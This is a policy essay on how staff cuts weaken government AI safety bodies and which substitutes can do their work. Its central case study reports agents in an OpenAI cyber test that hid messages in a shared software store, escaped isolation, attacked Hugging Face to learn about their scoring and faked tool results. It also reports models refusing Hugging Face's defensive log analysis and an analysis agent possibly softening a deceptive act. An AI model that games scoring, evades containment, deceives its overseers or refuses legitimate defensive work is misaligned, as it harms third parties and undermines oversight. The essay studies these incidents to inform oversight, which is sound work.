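FEMA requires every agency to have a reconstitution manager, who plans and leads its recovery. It recommends that this person have no other continuity role. A body of 20 can't spare someone full-time, but if the person who runs the daily emergency work also leads the rebuilding, they will probably put it off. One of the two managers in the example could spend a fixed day each week on recruitment, training and the list of suspended work.

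### Does coping well invite further cuts?

A body that copes well may make the lost staff look unnecessary. Officials see that reports still go out and nobody complains, so they cut again. The damage may be hidden in unpaid overtime, lighter checks and slowly growing delays. On this view, careful preparation helps the people who make the cuts, and staff would do better to let something fail visibly.

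The concern that coping with cuts invites more of them is reasonable, because officials do cite continued output in defence of cuts. The Education Department did this when it said it had kept meeting its legal obligations. But it is much harder to show that coping causes further cuts. CISA kept its most visible services running, and the administration then proposed further cuts but also approved hundreds of new hires. Political priorities could explain both decisions.

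Letting work fail on purpose is a bad response to cuts because it would harm people who had no part in the decision, such as the customers of a water utility that nobody warned. It also may not win back the money. Officials could treat the failure as proof that the body was never effective, and many people would suspect the body of staging it, because agencies have a reputation for responding to budget cuts by closing whatever the public likes most, a tactic Americans call the Washington Monument strategy.

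It is better to keep the most important work going and make the losses easy to see. This is another reason to close whole functions instead of thinning every team. When an institute closes its standards team, companies notice and can object, whereas few outsiders would notice that three people were doing the work of five cyber testers. If the institute wrote its order of closure before the cut, it can also show that it did not choose the closures to provoke a public reaction.

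The record of suspended work serves the same purpose. The House Democrats who asked GAO to study CISA's losses wanted to know which activities had changed as a result, and a dated record would show much of that. An administration can stop a body from publishing such a record, as it stopped most of CAISI's evaluations. But auditors and congressional committees can still ask for it, and federal employees have a legal right to give Congress information, within the limits on classified and confidential material.

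The list of minimum crews carries a similar risk. A budget official who reads that 20 people can keep six teams intact may ask why the institute ever needed 30. The list should therefore include how long each function can stay suspended and what happens after that. For example, 20 people might be enough for the invented institute for six months, after which the cyber tests will be out of date unless someone resumes the research.

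## Who else can do the work?

When a government AI body loses its experts, other organisations can take over much of the technical work. Independent evaluators and the British institute have the skills, but they mostly see what AI companies agree to show them. Police, prosecutors and some regulators can demand evidence, though few employ people who can interpret an AI agent's records. AI tools can read those records quickly, but they make mistakes that are hard to catch.

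The table compares five possible substitutes. The ratings are judgements, based mainly on events in 2026.

| Substitute | Access | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Full, to their own systems | High | None when they judge their own products | None over anyone else | Fast, if the right people notice |
| Third-party evaluators | Whatever the company allows | High | Moderate, because they need the company's goodwill | None | Days to start, weeks to report |
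| Foreign institutes | Voluntary in Britain, compulsory in the EU | High at UK AISI | High | None in Britain, fines in the EU | Days to weeks |
| Other national and state agencies | Reports, and sometimes court orders | Good on cyber and law, usually limited on AI | High from companies, lower from politicians | The strongest | Hours for an emergency order, months for a case |
| AI tools | Whatever the staff give them | Broad but unreliable | Doubtful if the tool's maker is under review | None | Minutes to hours |

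### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could all fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory, and they learned to leave each other messages there.

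Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the report with Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

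The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage reveals that agents have taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes it offline, fixes some flaws and resumes testing on 7 July |
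| 8 July | Agents get out again and start a new message board | OpenAI does not notice until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | It does not know whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | It tells Hugging Face and goes public the next day |

Hugging Face, the victim, caught the intruders a week before OpenAI, their developer, recognised them. Hugging Face's alarm system used an AI model to pick out unusual events in its server logs, according to *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* in The Indian Express. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already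 done so.

OpenAI had better access than anyone else, but its staff did not put the evidence together. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand what it meant, a problem that more access would not have fixed.

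It is also risky to expect other victims to do as well as Hugging Face, which has its own AI engineers and models. A water utility would probably need outside help to find an intruder that worked through a weekend and took thousands of separate actions.

No government body visibly took part in the investigation, though agencies may have helped in private. OpenAI's first public statement and later updates named the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood as outside helpers, but no government investigator (OpenAI, 2026). The director of the US institute happened to resign on 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had kept a low profile on safety testing while companies disclosed cyberattacks that involved their models.

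A public body could have done useful work between 16 and 20 July. An official with contacts at every large developer could have asked each of them to check whether the agents were theirs. That would have given OpenAI a reason to look, though it might not have found the answer any sooner.

### A slower warning in Australia

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI about a day after the company noticed suspicious activity. The Australian government waited much longer for news of a breach of an online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The government received a report only on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

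A private company decided when to tell Australian officials about the breach. Unless the officials had already found it themselves, they lost weeks in which they could have looked for stolen data and closed the gap.

A reporting law in another country would not necessarily have helped Australia. Reports under California's law, for example, go to the state's emergency office, and Australia would benefit only if someone in that office recognised the danger and knew whom to call in Canberra. An office that has lost its liaison staff may be unable to do either.

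### What METR and Redwood could examine

The outside investigation started quickly. METR and Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI went public, and three researchers began work at its offices that evening. Over three visits, they spent six days there and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

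OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The agreement left out several important subjects:

- the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- how training had produced this behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work

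The researchers also could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not test whether it would do the same thing again or something worse.

The researchers' evidence improved because OpenAI invited them back. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

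The investigation corrected at least one important point. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

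OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and capped direct quotations of the agents' reasoning at 30. METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had marked. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also disclosed that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. This limited its independence, though it stands by its findings.

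A full investigation would have gone further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, with a law requiring developers to grant it after serious incidents.

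### Are outside evaluators better placed than government?

There is a good case for relying on evaluators like METR. They can pay more than the civil service, hire during a government hiring freeze, and keep working through a shutdown. A company may also be more open with an evaluator that cannot fine it. METR published its findings, whereas officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

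The Associated Press reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord agreeing to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role would remain for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators.

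The main objection to relying on evaluators is that companies can restrict their access or stop using them. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter in a later lawsuit, but it would not restore an evaluator's access.

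An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company for months, would solve some of these problems. Someone who was already at OpenAI in May might have heard about the first message boards and asked why the tests were continuing. But a long stay can make an evaluator more dependent on the company and friendlier with its staff. It would help if a public body chose the evaluator and the company had to explain publicly any decision to end the evaluator's access. The public body would need a few experts of its own to set the terms and judge the work.

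The number of investigators is also limited. Three people did METR's investigation on site, during an unusually large incident. If two developers had incidents in the same week, they might compete for the same investigators, much as US disaster agencies drew on the same shrinking pool of borrowed staff.

### Can Britain test American models for the United States?

UK AISI already does some of this work. In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cited a UK AISI evaluation as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complicated cyber operations. The evaluation compared leading closed models with ones anyone can download. UK AISI's vulnerability reports to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered American models, as did its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

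Published British test results can save the United States from repeating work. A model's ability to break into a test network does not depend on which country runs the test, and British results may be easier to trust when American politics affects who runs the US institute. If CAISSI lost its cyber testers, it could sensibly use the British results to cover part of the gap within days.

But the British institute cannot replace a domestic one. It chooses what to test based on British priorities, and American officials cannot require it to answer an urgent question. It also needs the developers' consent. The US government could cut off its access too, perhaps unintentionally. In June, an order closed Anthropic's strongest models to foreign users, and another like it could cover a foreign institute unless officials made an exception.

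Someone in Washington also has to understand the British results. An official who cannot tell whether a score reflects the model itself or how testers set it up may trust the score too much or ignore it.

Testing also creates risks. METR's report refers to a UK AISI incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests. An institute that took on another country's testing would need more computers and more people to watch the agents.

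The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers, but it exists to enforce European law, and the US government has no right to the information it obtains.

### Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

Several new federal bodies have AI-related duties, but none tests models the way CAISSI does. Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026, is a clearinghouse for software flaws, including those AI models discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record reported that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system that receives reports. Another part of the clearinghouse checks the reports, ranks them and coordinates repairs.

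Gold Eagle could help considerably with one part of an incident like the Hugging Face attack. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory about a flaw that its agents had exploited, and a clearinghouse could help warn other organisations that use the same software. But the agents escaped two days later through a different flaw, and Hugging Face could not have learned from a list of flaws that the intruders came from OpenAI.

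Gold Eagle's success will depend on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Companies also have state and private alternatives, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Gold Eagle relies partly on CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, so this useful system may not come with the people needed to run it.

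The June executive order that created Gold Eagle also directed the government to recruit more cyber specialists through the US Tech Force. This programme lets nearly 30 technology companies place about 1,000 employees in government departments for two years each, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. It could bring in scarce skills quickly, but an employee who expects to return to a developer should not judge that developer's model or a rival's.

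The Super Intelligence Force is mainly a coordinating body. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around February 2027. The Force will also review how the government receives reports of breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter.

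In October the Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want good relations with the White House will probably comply, because the request comes from the president's own task force. But someone has to read the reports, and if the Force relies on CAISSI for that, it adds to the centre's work instead of replacing it.

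Prosecutors have more legal power. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force as focused on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit that focus well. Computer-crime laws generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

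### What the states can do

The reporting laws in California, Illinois and New York impose duties that don't depend on a federal institute's staffing. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report and provides for an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. But these laws do not by themselves create a team that can test a model.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the wording matters. It is unclear whether California law required OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to report the attack. If it did, and the 15-day reporting period started on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the answer probably depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained tool results that agents had faked. The agents did this as small experiments to learn how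 to fool the scorer, so lawyers could argue either way.

METR published that finding on 26 August, more than three weeks after the deadline would have passed. On 4 August, California would have relied largely on OpenAI's own view of whether its agents had deceived the company. A state office with a specialist in AI agents could at least have known what questions to ask.

Federal policy also makes the states a less secure substitute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states with laws that the administration considers onerous. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the order to face legal obstacles. A new Justice Department task force has since absorbed an earlier AI task force, apparently the one the order created.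 A state that hires experts to fill a federal gap may therefore have to defend its AI law in court against the federal government.

### Can AI tools replace the missing staff?

AI tools made the METR investigation possible. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all the transcripts were that long, one person would need about 74 working years to read them. Using AI agents, three people produced a useful account within a month.

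Hugging Face had a similar experience on a smaller scale when it used a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The first models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack code from an attacker. So it switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company's advice to have a capable model checked and ready before an incident.

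A government body should follow that advice, though it may not want to rely on a Chinese model, since one of CAISSI's tasks is to look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. It would also need money, because METR's six days of analysis used credit worth about 4% of CAISSI's yearly budget.

These cases do not show that AI can make up for lost regulators, because both involved strong technical teams using AI to do more, rather than teams trying to keep up their normal work after a cut. Evidence from a regulator is less encouraging. The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, after large staff cuts. Within weeks, employees told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies. They found it useful for tasks such as summarising meetings, but someone who has to check every citation may save little time.

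METR had similar trouble with its analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which three people could not check thoroughly.

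Checking a sample helps less than it might seem to. Suppose staff read 30 randomly chosen AI summaries and find no serious errors. If 10% of all the summaries were wrong, the chance of that happening would still be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

So the check would make an error rate above 10% unlikely, but it could not rule out a rate of 5% or 8%. At 8%, about 100 of the 1,300 summaries would have serious errors, and one of those might describe the most important event. Staff can also test the tool with planted faults, as they would a human team. Both checks need people who would recognise an error, so a body that has lost all its specialists cannot safely replace them with software.

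### When a model judges its own developer

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which other copies of the model had taken part. OpenAI, which made the model, supplied the computing credit and had to switch off safeguards that initially blocked the work. A company under investigation could in theory slow the investigators down by leaving such safeguards on.

The model's judgement was a larger concern. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly on the grounds that other agents on the message board had approved the change.

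METR saw no clear sign that either analysis agent had lied. The simpler explanation is that the model tends to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it is reading about. But METR could not rule out deliberate deception, since the same model had knowingly helped other agents do things outside their task, and METR was not confident that it would have noticed deception.

Investigators could use a model from a different developer to avoid having a model judge copies of itself, but this might create other problems. A rival company could gain from a harsh report, and its model may have learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. It is safer to give the same records to models from several developers and have people read the passages where the models disagree. People should also read some passages where the models agree, in case they all missed the same thing.

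### What only a public authority can do

A public authority with the right legal powers can compel evidence that private investigators can only request. METR had to accept OpenAI's statements on several points, including its reason for starting the investigation period on 26 June. An authority with those powers could have checked that date, spoken to staff the company had not put forward and ordered the company to preserve the prototype for testing. CAISSI lacks such powers, and the June executive order did not grant them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, 2026) describes the order as relying on incentives and partnership. In the United States, the job of demanding evidence would currently fall to prosecutors, courts, congressional committees or regulators with other duties.

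Public authorities can also use classified information. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whether it came from a criminal, a foreign government or a test that had gone wrong. Intelligence agencies may be able to compare an attack like this with classified information about known groups. They can share some of that information with private experts who have security clearances, but the government decides who gets a clearance and what they may see.

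Finally, a government can order a developer to act. METR can recommend that a developer shut down a model, and UK AISI can publish a worrying result, but neither can make the company stop. The US administration issued such an order for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June and relaxed it weeks later, The Record reported. An order like this might stop a dangerous model in time, or it might take a useful one away from the people defending hospitals and power grids. Without its own testers, the government would have to rely on the developer, its rivals or a foreign institute to judge which was more likely.
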